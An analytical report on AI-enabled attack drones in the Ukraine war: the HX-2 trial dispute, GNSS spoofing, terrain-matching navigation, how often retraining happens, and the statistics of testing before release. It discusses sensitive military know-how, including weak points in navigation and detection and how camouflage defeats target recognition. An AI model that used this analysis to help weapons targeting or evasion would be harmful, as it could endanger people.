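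### The HX-2 dispute

The most detailed public dispute over a drone's frontline trials concerns the HX-2, a strike drone with a stated range of up to 100 km, made by the Munich company Helsing. Germany pays for the HX-2s that Ukraine receives. In November 2025 a unit in the German defence ministry prepared a presentation on Helsing's drones, and Bloomberg reported its contents in January 2026.

Only 25% of the HX-2s launched successfully in frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, according to Kyiv Post's account of a presentation. The HX-2 and its simpler predecessor, the HF-1, were both supposed to have terminal guidance, midcourse guidance and visual target acquisition, but they lacked the AI components for all three. bb.lv's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026) also mentions mechanical problems with the catapult. Three people told Bloomberg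 that jamming cut the drones' links with their operators near the front, according to Kutielieva and Balachuk's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*.

Helsing rejected many of these findings, including the high rate of launch failures. It told The Defense Post that Bloomberg's main source was "unapproved and unverified" (*Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*). A ministry spokeswoman confirmed that the ministry's management hadn't reviewed or approved the slides. The figures could still be right, and the officials who compiled them had no obvious reason to discredit a drone that Germany was paying for. But none of these accounts gives the number of drones tested, so the 25% could describe only a few launches.

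Chomsky reports in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* that Helsing also cited hit rates at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. These figures could still be compatible with the presentation. If a crew tries to launch 100 drones, 25 take off and all 25 hit, the hit rate is 100% per flight but 25% per drone. The company's evidence of demand is also unclear. Chomsky quotes it as saying that one unit had requested more than 1,000 additional drones, whereas The Defense Post reports orders for more than 1,000.

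A reporter for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) later joined an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (July 2026) reports that a motor failed to start and that the crew had trouble connecting the drone to its ground station. The drone took off on the second attempt, but clouds had moved in, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew aborted the mission. On its next deployment, in better weather and without the reporter, the crew hit a truck.

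The crew's commander, call sign Black, said the HX-2 can identify targets independently and flies on autonomously once the pilot has confirmed one. So at least this unit had the target-acquisition software that the presentation described as missing. Black added that the drone is vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones, and that it can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed.

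Only that last fault clearly concerns the recognition model. Catapults, motors and ground stations are separate equipment, and jamming affects the link. Testing a drone without target-recognition software can't show how good the software is, so the presentation is no evidence that a Helsing model had lost value. The cloud problem is harder to classify because DW doesn't explain why cloud made navigation difficult. Cloud below the drone would hide the ground from the pilot and from any software that navigates by camera.

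Every burned truck left beside a road becomes a decoy that nobody had to build. If a stretch of road has 10 working trucks and 30 wrecks, and the detector flags 80% of each, only a quarter of its detections are working trucks. An HX-2 pilot can refuse to confirm a wreck as a target, but only while the video link works.

Later reports are favourable to Helsing. In June 2026 the German newspaper Welt reported, according to InternetUA, that an American reconnaissance drone couldn't work effectively during a US Army exercise in Lithuania with heavy jamming, so soldiers used the HX-2 to search for targets as well as to attack them. In November the German procurement office announced that the HX-2 had passed live-fire tests. The office gave no hit rate, and the drone's overall qualification was still under way, as Wiegold (2026) reports in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch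 in diesem Jahr*.

*Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Helsing claimed a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of trials in Portugal, some of them against moving targets. The organisers jammed satellite navigation all the way to the target, but Helsing's description doesn't mention jamming the link to the operator, which was the subject of the complaint from Ukraine. Helsing also didn't say how many attempts there were. If there were only ten, a drone that hits three times in four would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of hitting every time.

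Use at the front should provide a better answer. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown there in sufficient numbers for a fundamental assessment, and the company did not answer a question about the hit rate. By October, an unnamed industry source was telling Rozouvan that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of missions with the HX-2 since October 2025. The source spoke of "our end-users", so they probably have an interest in selling the drone. Thousands of missions would be ample for an assessment, but neither Helsing nor Ukraine appears to have published one.

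### False positions

When spoofing sends a drone to the wrong place, a pilot may notice that the landscape is wrong, but a self-targeting drone would attack any truck it found there, including a farmer's.

*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) reports simulations in which false satellite navigation (GNSS) signals displaced a single drone by 1.1 to 5.6 metres while its telemetry showed no displacement and its built-in checks raised no alarm. In a simulated swarm of eight, the drones' satellite-derived positions drifted by 10.1 metres, and a check of their positions relative to one another barely reacted. Four of the drones also had a visual reference at a known position, which the software used to recover their positions to within 0.33 metres and those of the other four to within 0.39 metres.

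An error of ten metres would rarely stop a detector from finding a truck, since the truck would probably still be in view, but it could make a drone with a small warhead and fixed coordinates miss. The visual reference also had a short range. In the single-drone test, its error stayed at about 6 cm up to roughly 4 metres, then rose sharply as the landmarks left the camera's view.

Tests with real signals show that radio defences, like truck detectors, can lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, recorded jamming and spoofing in two outdoor areas on the Norwegian island of Andøya and compared 17 types of model that classify interference. Accuracy reached nearly 99% when models were trained and tested in the same area, but fell substantially when they were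 tested in the other. A drone that relied on such a classifier to choose its response to jamming would need updates for that model as well as for its target-recognition model.

### Steering by stored pictures

Navigation interference can defeat even large weapons. In 2026, Ukraine's Lima electronic-warfare system diverted two ballistic missiles from a government site in Kyiv into the Dnipro river, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by RBC-Ukraine. Both armies therefore want drones that can find their position without a satellite signal.

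One method is to load pictures of the ground along the route onto the drone before launch. In flight, the drone estimates its position from accelerometers and gyroscopes, whose small errors add up. The software periodically compares the camera image with the stored pictures, finds the best match and corrects the estimate.

In October 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russia had put terrain-matching navigation on its Geran-4 and Geran-5 long-range attack drones. The system operates through a flight controller called Susanin and needs only ordinary Google images for basic orientation, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026). A few days earlier, Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, had said that the upgraded Geran-4 uses Susanin alongside satellite and inertial navigation.

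There is better evidence that the Geran-4 carries the system than that the Geran-5 does. HUR lists it among the Geran-4's components, but Linnemann's *Geran-5 K5* (2026) found no such entry for the Geran-5. Linnemann traced the report of a modified Geran-5, the K5, to a Ukrainian Telegram channel and noted that the system's reliability remained an open question. Two days later, NV reported that the K5 had a similar system.

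Beskrestnov said that electronic warfare does not affect a drone flying by terrain images, which is true of the image matching because it uses no radio signal. But the Geran-5 also carries a modem for a mesh network, in which radios relay one another's signals, and jamming could cut that connection. A drone that combines image matching with satellite positions may also be vulnerable to spoofing if its software gives false satellite positions too much weight.

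Beskrestnov also said that Russia had already used similar technology on the smaller Molniya. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia in July was flying to a preset point, although the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code suggests that it was not.

### Why a stored map ages

The stored pictures also go out of date, because they show the ground as it was when photographed, before any later snow, ploughing or shelling. *SASGeo*, a 2026 proposal for more reliable map matching, lists season, light and the age of the map among the things that can make a drone's view differ from its reference image. *Beyond Matching to Tiles*, also from 2026, tested a visual navigation model on about 9,000 new images from four cities. It attributes part of the model's error to drone and satellite pictures being taken in different seasons and at different times.

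Snow also weakens the navigation that a drone depends on between map corrections. *One year in a forest* tested software that estimates a ground robot's movement by comparing successive camera images, using data from summer and winter. One program's drift exceeded 7% on winter images alone and fell to 5% when at least 60% of the data came from summer. The 2026 paper attributes the problem mainly to the flat, featureless surface of the snow. Its figures won't carry over directly to drones, but a drone with 7% drift would be 700 metres off after 10 km. Snow can therefore increase the need for map corrections while making them harder to obtain.

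Better matching can keep a map usable for longer. *VISTA* (Shafferman, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) matched the arrangement of objects on the ground instead of fine image detail. In tests that included flights in different seasons, this improved recall, the share of true matches found, by up to 69% over established methods.

A height map may stay accurate longer than a colour map, since a dusting of snow barely changes the height of a wood. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* describes 2025 flight tests that used a stored height map. In one test, the researchers deliberately gave the system the wrong starting position, and it reduced the error to about 4 metres once trees came into view. Felling or burning those trees would make the height map out of date too.

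Replacing a map is usually easier than retraining a detector, because a crew can load newer pictures before launch and nobody has to label them. The crew may not even need a new photograph. *Functioning methods and algorithms of color vision-based correlation-extremal aircraft navigation system* (Scherbinin, Shevtsova and colleagues, 2013) described a way to produce reference images of one season from photographs of another. These images can't show changes that happened after the photographs were taken, such as a bridge collapse.

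When the match is poor, the software may do better to ignore it. *SASGeo* proposes an explicit option to withhold an uncertain position fix, much as a confidence threshold discards a weak detection. The drone then drifts for longer but avoids a sudden jump to the wrong place.

A defender can also deliberately change how the ground looks. An adviser to Ukraine's president warned in October that mass night attacks by camera-guided drones might force the country to reconsider blackouts, starting with roads and highways. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports that Russia is studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which a blackout would not affect.

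There is less evidence on deceiving visual navigation. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* describes a 2026 test with a ground robot and a drone that matched camera images against 500 stored ones. Over six routes, position errors were smallest without an attack. But the researchers inserted the disturbance directly into the navigation software, so the test doesn't show that anyone could do the same from outside the drone.

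### Retraining, radio settings or new hardware

These failures need different repairs, and some need none of the three.

| Failure | Likely cure |
|---|---|
| Detector misses a new paint scheme | Retraining |
| Detector flags wrecks as targets | Retraining, if wrecks look different enough |
| Interference classifier fails in a new area | Retraining |
| Jamming on frequencies the radio can avoid | New radio settings |
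| Jamming on every frequency the radio can use | New hardware, such as another radio or a fibre-optic cable |
| Catapult or motor fails | Hardware repair or redesign |
| Target-recognition software is missing | Installation, or new hardware if the computer can't run it |
| Stored map is out of date | New reference images |
| Cloud hides the ground | Better weather or a different sensor |

The firmware that let Mavic pilots change frequencies is an example of new radio settings. The reports don't always give enough detail to identify the fix. The Defense Post reports that Russian jamming and rough terrain prompted upgrades to Ghost, a reconnaissance drone from the US company Anduril, but doesn't say what Anduril changed. The HX-2's trouble with its ground station could have come from a setting, a software error or a loose cable.

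A serious fault early in a mission can hide a fault in the model. Suppose, in an invented example, that 25% of drones launch, 60% of those keep their link long enough to reach the search area, and the detector then recognises 80% of targets. If every recognised target is hit, 100 drones produce 12 hits. New paint that cuts recognition to 30% reduces the hits to four or five. Retraining could at best restore the original 12, whereas a catapult that launched 90% of the drones would produce 16 hits with the old model.

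A developer who sees only the number of hits can't tell what to repair. That requires a record of where each mission failed, and jamming may have cut off that record too. A drone maker can release frequent updates that change radio settings or fix the autopilot without changing the recognition model, so the number of updates doesn't show how often the model was retrained.

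## Manufacturers' accounts: how often drone software is updated

*Warcrafted* is a catalogue of Ukrainian weapons for foreign investors and partners, produced by Tech Force in UA, an association of manufacturers, and KI Insights, a research unit backed by the Kyiv Independent. It describes its products as evolving "on a near-weekly basis". If this also applied to recognition models, an update lag of about a week would be realistic. By the earlier shelf-life formula, a detector would then keep most of its value even against an opponent who repaints every two months.

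But the catalogue also lists jammers, naval drones, balloons, ammunition and training simulators, and a product can "evolve" through a hardware change such as a better antenna. The claim could also be true of the catalogue as a whole but not of any single product. If 50 products each changed once a year, at different times, something in the catalogue would change almost every week. The introduction also attributes the pace to turning battlefield feedback into new prototypes, but these may take months to reach soldiers.

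### What the update figures count

A representative of DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of armed ground robots, told Business Insider that the company updates the robots' software every few weeks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *NATO impressed by Ukrainian combat robots, praise their key battlefield edge* (2026). The company sends the updates remotely to add features and fix bugs. Oleh Fedorishin, its director of research and development, said engineers can fix programming errors within minutes during combat. Charter97 (2026), also citing Business Insider, adds that DevDroid runs a round-the-clock chat with each unit and makes a major modification every six months.

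The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that DevDroid has added AI-assisted target detection to its robots, so some of these updates may have included a new recognition model, but neither account of the updates mentions one. Fixing an error in minutes is unlikely to involve retraining, because nobody could collect and label new pictures that quickly.

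Mike Dewhirst, chief executive of the British company Evolve Dynamics, told Reuters in March 2024 that the company had upgraded its Sky Mantis reconnaissance drone 85 times in two and a half years, or about once every 11 days. Some upgrades might change software and others hardware, he said in the interview, which is reported in Euromaidan Press' *UK firm upgrades Ukraine drones to outwit Russian jamming*. The company was working on radio links that are harder to jam, and the article doesn't mention target recognition. The count starts in about autumn 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion, so the pace during the war may have been faster than the average.

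A manufacturer that releases an upgrade every 11 days may take longer than that to develop each one. For example, a team that needs 44 days per upgrade can release one every 11 days by working on four at once, each at a different stage. Soldiers who report a new kind of jamming would then wait at least 44 days for a remedy, so the update lag in the shelf-life formula would be 44 days.

The often-quoted figure of eight weeks comes from Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, then commandant of the Royal Air Force's Air and Space Warfare Centre. He told an electronic-warfare conference in 2023 that a team producing version 1.1 has eight weeks to produce version 1.2. Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023) reports that Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer and technology entrepreneur, told the same conference that everything he was showing would be obsolete within two months.

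Crawford and Kalinin were estimating how soon an opponent makes a product obsolete, which is closer to the formula's T (the time between countermeasures) than to its L (the update lag). The earlier worked example also used a T of 56 days, but that number was invented. The two officers were describing a contest fought mainly over radio links, so their estimates don't show that new paint schemes or decoys appear every eight weeks.

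The shortest figure is for The Fourth Law's lock-on module, TFL-1. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, reports that users can install its software updates in minutes. This figure covers only the time needed to put a finished update on a drone, so it doesn't show how often the company releases updates.

The table also includes Zvook, the microphone network described earlier, because its figure does concern a recognition model.

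| Product or speaker | Stated figure | What it measures | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of Ukrainian weapons | Nearly every week | Changes across many products | Not specified |
| DevDroid robots, software | Every few weeks | Time between releases | Features and bug fixes |
| DevDroid robots, major modifications | Every six months | Time between versions | Hardware |
| Sky Mantis | About every 11 days | Average time between upgrades | Radio links; software or hardware |
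| Crawford and Kalinin | About two months | Time until a product is obsolete | Mainly radio links and jamming |
| TFL-1 | Minutes | Installation time | Software, not specified further |
| Zvook | About a week | Time to collect recordings of a new threat | Recognition model for sound |

### How often developers retrain recognition models

No developer in these statements claims to retrain an image-recognition model every week. Zvook comes closest, but its one-week figure covers only the collection of recordings. Training, checking and distributing the new version come afterwards, and CSIS doesn't say how long those steps take. Zvook's microphones also survive every encounter and keep recording, whereas an attack drone usually observes a truck only once.

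CSIS describes upgrades to image models as "continuous" and retraining as frequent, but gives no interval. The US company Skydio, which supplies reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, told CSIS that its computer-vision teams continuously refine their detection models for ordinary and thermal cameras. However, "continuously" may describe the engineers' work rather than how often drones receive a new model.

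UNITED24 Media reported in October 2026 that Ukraine's defence ministry adds new data every day to train models. Daily additions don't require daily retraining, since a team could add pictures every day and train a new model on them twice a year.

The published results don't show how much difference the new data makes. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the training data is continuously supplemented, but it puts detection at 70% of all enemy targets, about the same as its 2025 figure for Avengers. Russian countermeasures may have cancelled out improvements, or the ministry may have reused an old figure.

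Weekly retraining is technically possible, since retraining a small model can take hours once a developer has labelled pictures. A company that retrained weekly would also have reason to keep that secret from Russia. On this evidence, it is reasonable to believe that Ukrainian developers retrain image models repeatedly, but the evidence is not good enough to state the interval in days.

### From new footage to an installed model

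Developers need pictures of a new paint scheme to train a model to recognize trucks painted that way. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026). Only a few minutes of that footage may show the new paint. The existing model is poorly suited to finding those minutes because it misses the trucks developers most need to see.

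According to CSIS, operators using VEZHA, the ministry's video-streaming system, watch a stream together and log what they see, such as tank positions, with screenshots. If one of them logs a striped truck that the software missed, developers know which footage to check. But footage kept only on a unit's own computer won't appear in any central search, and Euromaidan Press reports that data is often scattered across units and databases.

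The next step is labelling, in which people draw a rectangle around each vehicle and assign it a class. The defence ministry didn't have enough staff to do this alone, according to CSIS, so volunteers and private companies helped. The ministry's team wrote common rules covering details such as image resolution and season, because inconsistent labels make a model less reliable. The team also built models to help people label footage, but such models are least useful with a new countermeasure. If the software misses a painted truck, a person has to notice it and draw the rectangle.

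A developer for Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Walrus told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data, along with training, is always the most expensive and time-consuming part of building a good model. He was speaking about model development in general, and an update for one paint scheme may need much less labelling. Labelling 3,000 pictures, a number in line with Humphreys's estimate for Russia's striped trucks, would take 25 hours at 30 seconds each, so four people could finish in a day. Collecting the pictures would probably take longer.

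After retraining, developers check the new model on pictures it hasn't seen. CSIS reports that the ministry keeps a separate validation set for this. For a particular tank, the set includes pictures of it in other colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and behind anti-drone netting. Pictures of a new paint scheme have to be added to this set too, or developers can't tell whether the update worked. Pictures reserved for checking can't be used for training, so developers have even fewer to train on when the collection is already small.

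Some versions also go to a proving ground. UNITED24 Media reports that a Ukrainian technology can go from an idea to real-world testing within weeks. The ministry's Iron Range conducted more than 550 tests in its first year, or about 11 a week across all manufacturers and product types. If 50 companies each released a new version every week, testing every version there would have taken about 2,600 tests a year. So either companies release new versions less often than weekly, or most releases are never tested at the range.

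The new model must then work on every type of drone that will carry it. CSIS reports that fitting the ZIR recognition kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month because engineers must adjust it manually. Later software updates should be much quicker. But TFL-1 is available on drones from dozens of manufacturers, and each combination of camera and airframe is another on which an update could cause problems.

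In an invented example, collecting pictures takes 14 days, labelling 2, retraining 1, checking 3, and release and installation 10, so the update lag is 30 days. Getting footage from units in half the time would save a week, while a computer that trains the model twice as fast would save only half a day. This fits what Jack, another National Guard developer, told Euromaidan Press, that a central, secure database makes development significantly more efficient.

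### Why small models are quicker to replace

CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies keep both their models and their training datasets small. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of pictures, multiplied by the number of passes through them and the computation per picture. Each retraining in the patch experiment by Bayer and colleagues processed over 10 million pictures, counting each repeat. Training on 5,000 pictures with the same 100 passes would process 500,000, a twentieth as many. If the smaller model also needed a quarter of the computation per picture, training that would have taken 80 hours would take one hour.

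Developers also start with open-source models that have already learned to recognise edges, wheels and other common features, so training on the new pictures only has to adjust what the model has learned. Small models are also easier to send. A model with 3 million parameters stored in two bytes each takes up 6 megabytes, which a technician can transfer over a weak connection, while one with 300 million parameters takes up 600 megabytes.

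A narrow task also requires less data. The ministry's Avengers team found that small models made for particular kinds of footage could be much more accurate than a single general model. A drone maker can ask the ministry for footage that matches its drone's camera, resolution and flight altitude, and leave out images the drone would never encounter.

The drawback is that developers have more models to maintain. Jack pointed out that tracking at night with a thermal camera is a different problem from tracking in daylight, and that detecting a distant Shahed is different from following a quadcopter 200 metres away. Each task needs its own training and evaluation. If a company has five models for recognising trucks from different heights and in different light, a new paint scheme may require retraining all five, each with its own pictures. A small dataset also has less room for examples of old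 countermeasures, which developers need to keep.

### Who holds the footage

The ministry's training platform, Avengers Labs, contains 5 million labelled frames, most of them from the military's Delta battlefield-management system. At 30 frames a second, that equals about 46 hours of continuous video, which shows how little of Ukraine's footage people can label by hand. The collection is far more useful than 46 hours of film, however, because labellers would normally choose varied frames instead of consecutive ones.

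Companies submit code for training and checking a model, and the ministry's platform runs it on the pictures. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* quotes Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, as saying that developers cannot copy or extract the data. This reduces the risk that footage showing Ukrainian positions and tactics will leak. It may also make errors harder to diagnose, because developers can't take away the frames the model missed and so have less opportunity to study why it missed them.

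Rules that the Ukrainian government adopted in March 2026 require a company to sign a licence and pass checks on its owners and its links to Russia before it can join the platform. This delays a company's first model but needn't delay each later update. In August, Britain announced that its companies and researchers would get access to insights from the platform, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* (2026).

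The ministry offers a second training environment, Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on software from the US company Palantir. It began with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shaheds, according to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. More than 100 Ukrainian companies now have access, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The data that the ministry describes is mainly for interceptor drones, so the number of companies with access is little evidence of how quickly anyone can respond to painted trucks.

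A much larger archive belongs to OCHI, a nonprofit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said it had collected 2 million hours of video since 2022 (The Japan Times, 2024). Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, gives a similar total for the government portal that opened to allies in March 2026, and says the portal grows by more than five terabytes a day. Since the total matches OCHI's figure from 18 months earlier, the two archives may have been confused. Ritters also says allies have "direct access" to the footage, which conflicts with Myronenko's account.

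In June 2026 an American company, Enabled Intelligence, announced a separate collection of more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that the footage is already labelled and available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, did not disclose the footage's source. He said that buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type", but he has a commercial interest in that claim, and no archive can contain every future countermeasure. Russia's striped trucks first appeared in photographs about two weeks before the announcement, so the collection probably includes little footage of them.

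Large archives are most useful for building a good general model, but an update needs the newest footage. Even a large collection can suddenly become less relevant. In 2022 the Avengers team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along Ukrainian roads. CSIS reports that the footage and the models trained on it became less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and stopped moving freely along those roads. The team had to switch to drone video, which showed vehicles at different sizes and from different angles.

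### Old versions at the front

An update has no effect on a drone until it is installed, and even short installation times add up across many drones. If a technician needs 10 minutes to unpack, update and repack each drone, updating 1,000 drones would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. Remote updates avoid much of this work, but a drone stored in a crate with its battery disconnected can't receive one.

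Storage can cancel out the benefit of fast development. Suppose a developer needs 14 days to produce an update and can install it only at the factory, and each drone then spends 42 days in transport and storage. The update reaches the front after 56 days. If a new countermeasure appears every 56 days, the shelf-life formula gives an average recognition rate of 0.30. Updating every drone on day 14 would raise the average to 0.68, and updating only half of them that day would raise it to 0.49. An attack drone that goes from the factory to its target within days would largely avoid this problem, so heavy fighting may keep the software at the front more current.

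There is little public information on how long Ukrainian drones stay in storage or which software versions they carry. dev.ua's *Ukrainian The Fourth Law has attracted investment from Axon* reports that more than 50 military units use the company's products, but that doesn't show how many of their drones have the newest software. Litnarovych reports that soldiers earn extra "e-points", which they can exchange for equipment, when they use the AI-equipped version of the Vyriy-10 drone, which is fitted with TFL-1. He describes the points as a reward for using the drone, not for using its latest software.

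Access to the technology is also uneven. Walrus said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides had autonomous capabilities but did not use them widely, and that he expected adoption to increase within 18 months. A company may therefore work closely with a few well-connected brigades and update their drones quickly while others wait. Business Insider or a foreign delegation is more likely to hear about those brigades.

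### Whether Russia adapts as quickly

At the 2023 conference, Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, said of the Russians that "they're also learning". He believed that Ukraine could still adapt faster because its junior officers and soldiers have more freedom to act. Crawford said that Ukraine relies more on ideas from below, while Russia can direct its industry from above, which may make it slower to find a solution but better at producing it in quantity.

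Ukraine does not always move first. Russia introduced drones controlled through fibre-optic cable in 2024, and Ukraine quickly adopted them, the analyst Samuel Bendett told International Policy Digest.

Russia appears to be behind in organising training data. Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russia was still trying to develop a system like Delta. Dependence on Western servers had also made it harder for Russia to save footage from all its drones. Bendett described the Russian systems as a patchwork, available mostly to higher commanders. If this is right, camouflage may work for longer against Russian detectors than against Ukrainian ones.

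For a Ukrainian detector, the relevant comparison is between how fast Ukraine retrains it and how fast Russia adopts countermeasures. A Russian workshop with a few cans of paint may be able to change a truck's appearance in an afternoon, and it doesn't need a database to do so. Russia's slower progress with data matters more when a countermeasure has to be tuned against a particular model.

### How far to discount the manufacturers' figures

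Most of these speakers benefit from a reputation for speed. Tech Force in UA represents the companies in its catalogue and invites readers to contact those companies. The catalogue's introduction calls the products "verified" but also states that manufacturers supplied all the data and specifications. The Fourth Law has raised money from Axon, an American technology group. It also forecast that most frontline drones would have terminal guidance by mid-2026, which proved too optimistic.

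Effectiveness claims are more doubtful than release counts. Azhnyuk told Litnarovych in September 2025 that TFL-1 made drone strikes two to four times as effective, and dev.ua gives the same range. The claim would fit both a brigade whose success rate rose from 15% to 30% and one whose rate rose from 10% to 40%. Neither source explains how the company measured success or whether the figure changed as Russian defences adapted.

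Dewhirst's figure of 85 upgrades is more credible because the company could check it against its records. He may have included small changes, but a specific count leaves less room for exaggeration than describing a whole industry's pace as "near-weekly". DevDroid's "every few weeks" is also believable, because it is slower than the catalogue's claim and software companies in many industries release updates that often. Crawford wasn't selling a drone, but a short cycle strengthened his argument that the side that innovates fastest will win.

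There is no sound basis for applying a standard correction to manufacturers' claims, such as doubling every stated interval. In the earlier shelf-life example, a manufacturer who claimed a lag of one week when it was really two would mislead a buyer only slightly, because the longer lag lowers average recognition only from 0.74 to 0.68.

Mistaking a radio update for a new recognition model would be worse. Suppose a company updates its radios every week but its recognition model only every six months. By the earlier calculation for two sides acting on their own timetables, recognition would average about 0.38, even if each new model coped with every countermeasure seen so far. The weekly figure would be accurate for the radios, but a buyer who applied it to the recognition model would expect almost twice the recognition rate that soldiers got.

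## Statistical theory: how much testing fits between two updates

In the hypothetical 30-day update described earlier, developers spent three days checking the new model before release. Whether three days is enough depends on how rare a failure they want to rule out and how many useful trials they can run in a day.

The failure has to be something a good model rarely does. If every missed truck counted as a failure, a detector that recognises 80% of trucks would have about a 2 in a million chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. A more suitable failure is marking a civilian vehicle as a military target, so that each trial is one flight past a civilian vehicle.

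### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the software fails a share p of trials. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, testers choose n so that software with a failure rate of p would pass all n trials only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

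The table rounds n up to a whole trial.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Days at 40 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 299 | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 |

As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. The true rate may be much lower.

The test often rejects good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a true failure rate of no more than about 1 in 2,800. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials to rule out a rate of 1%.

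Passing the test is weaker evidence when a company tests several versions of a model. A version that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299 trials by luck. If the company tests five such versions, the chance that at least one passes and can be released is about 23%.

### Independent trials that resemble real use

The formula assumes that the outcome of one trial doesn't help predict the next. Suppose a day's 40 trials consist of eight flights past each of five vehicles. If the software treats a given vehicle the same way every time, the day supplies only five independent trials, and the limit is 45% instead of 7.2%. After 28 days, the limit would still be 45% if the flights used the same five vehicles, but it would fall to 2.1% if they used five new vehicles every day.

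Real trials usually lie between these extremes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results showing that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) proposes that assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation to see how much those doubts reduce their confidence.

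The trials also have to resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that a program's reliability can vary considerably between users, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from results in another.

An opponent makes this harder by partly choosing the environment. Suppose testers divide 280 trials equally among 20 combinations of vehicle type, season and camera. If none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate for that mixture is 1.1%. But the 14 trials of each combination, taken alone, only rule out failure rates above 19%. If Russian units then switched to vans of a kind that made up one twentieth of the test, the 19% limit would apply. Ruling out 1% separately for all 20 combinations would take 5,980 trials, or about 150 days at 40 a day.

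Testing on stored images is much quicker. At 30 images a second, a computer can test a detector on 2,995 images in under two minutes. However, stored images contain only what someone has already photographed, and the camouflage experiments showed that digital results often differ from physical ones. Flight trials are therefore more likely to delay a release.

### Weighing the test against the delay

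The figure of 40 flight trials a day is also invented. Ukraine's Iron Range runs about 11 tests a week, but one test may include many flights, so that rate is a poor guide to a realistic number of daily trials.

In the 30-day update, everything except checking took 27 days. The next table varies the number of test days and applies the shelf-life formula, assuming a new countermeasure every 56 days.

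| Test days | Clean trials | Failure rate ruled out above | Update lag (days) | Average recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% | 28 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.5% | 30 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 280 | 1.1% | 34 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 1,120 | 0.27% | 55 | 0.31 |

Each test day lowers average recognition by 0.5/56, or about 0.9 percentage points, because the old model stays in use for another day. This loss is the same for every added day, but the benefit shrinks. Extending the test from one day to seven lowers the limit by about six points but also lowers average recognition by about five points. Extending it from seven days to 28 lowers the limit by less than one point and average recognition by 19 points.

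These figures don't show that seven days is the right choice, because statistics can't determine how much recognition is worth giving up to reduce the risk to civilians. Testing makes the model safer only if somebody acts on the results, so what matters is how likely the test is to stop a bad version. If an update marks 10% of civilian vehicles as targets, one day of testing has a better than 98% chance of catching it. If it marks 1%, the chance is 33% after one day and 94% after seven. A short test is therefore enough for a developer who mainly fears a badly botched update, but not for one who has to rule out rarer errors.

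The loss from each test day also depends on the opponent. If a new countermeasure appeared every 28 days, a test day would lose 1.8 points, as long as the update arrived before the next countermeasure. If paint spreads gradually over 28 days, as in the earlier variant, extending the lag from seven days to eight loses only about 0.2 points.

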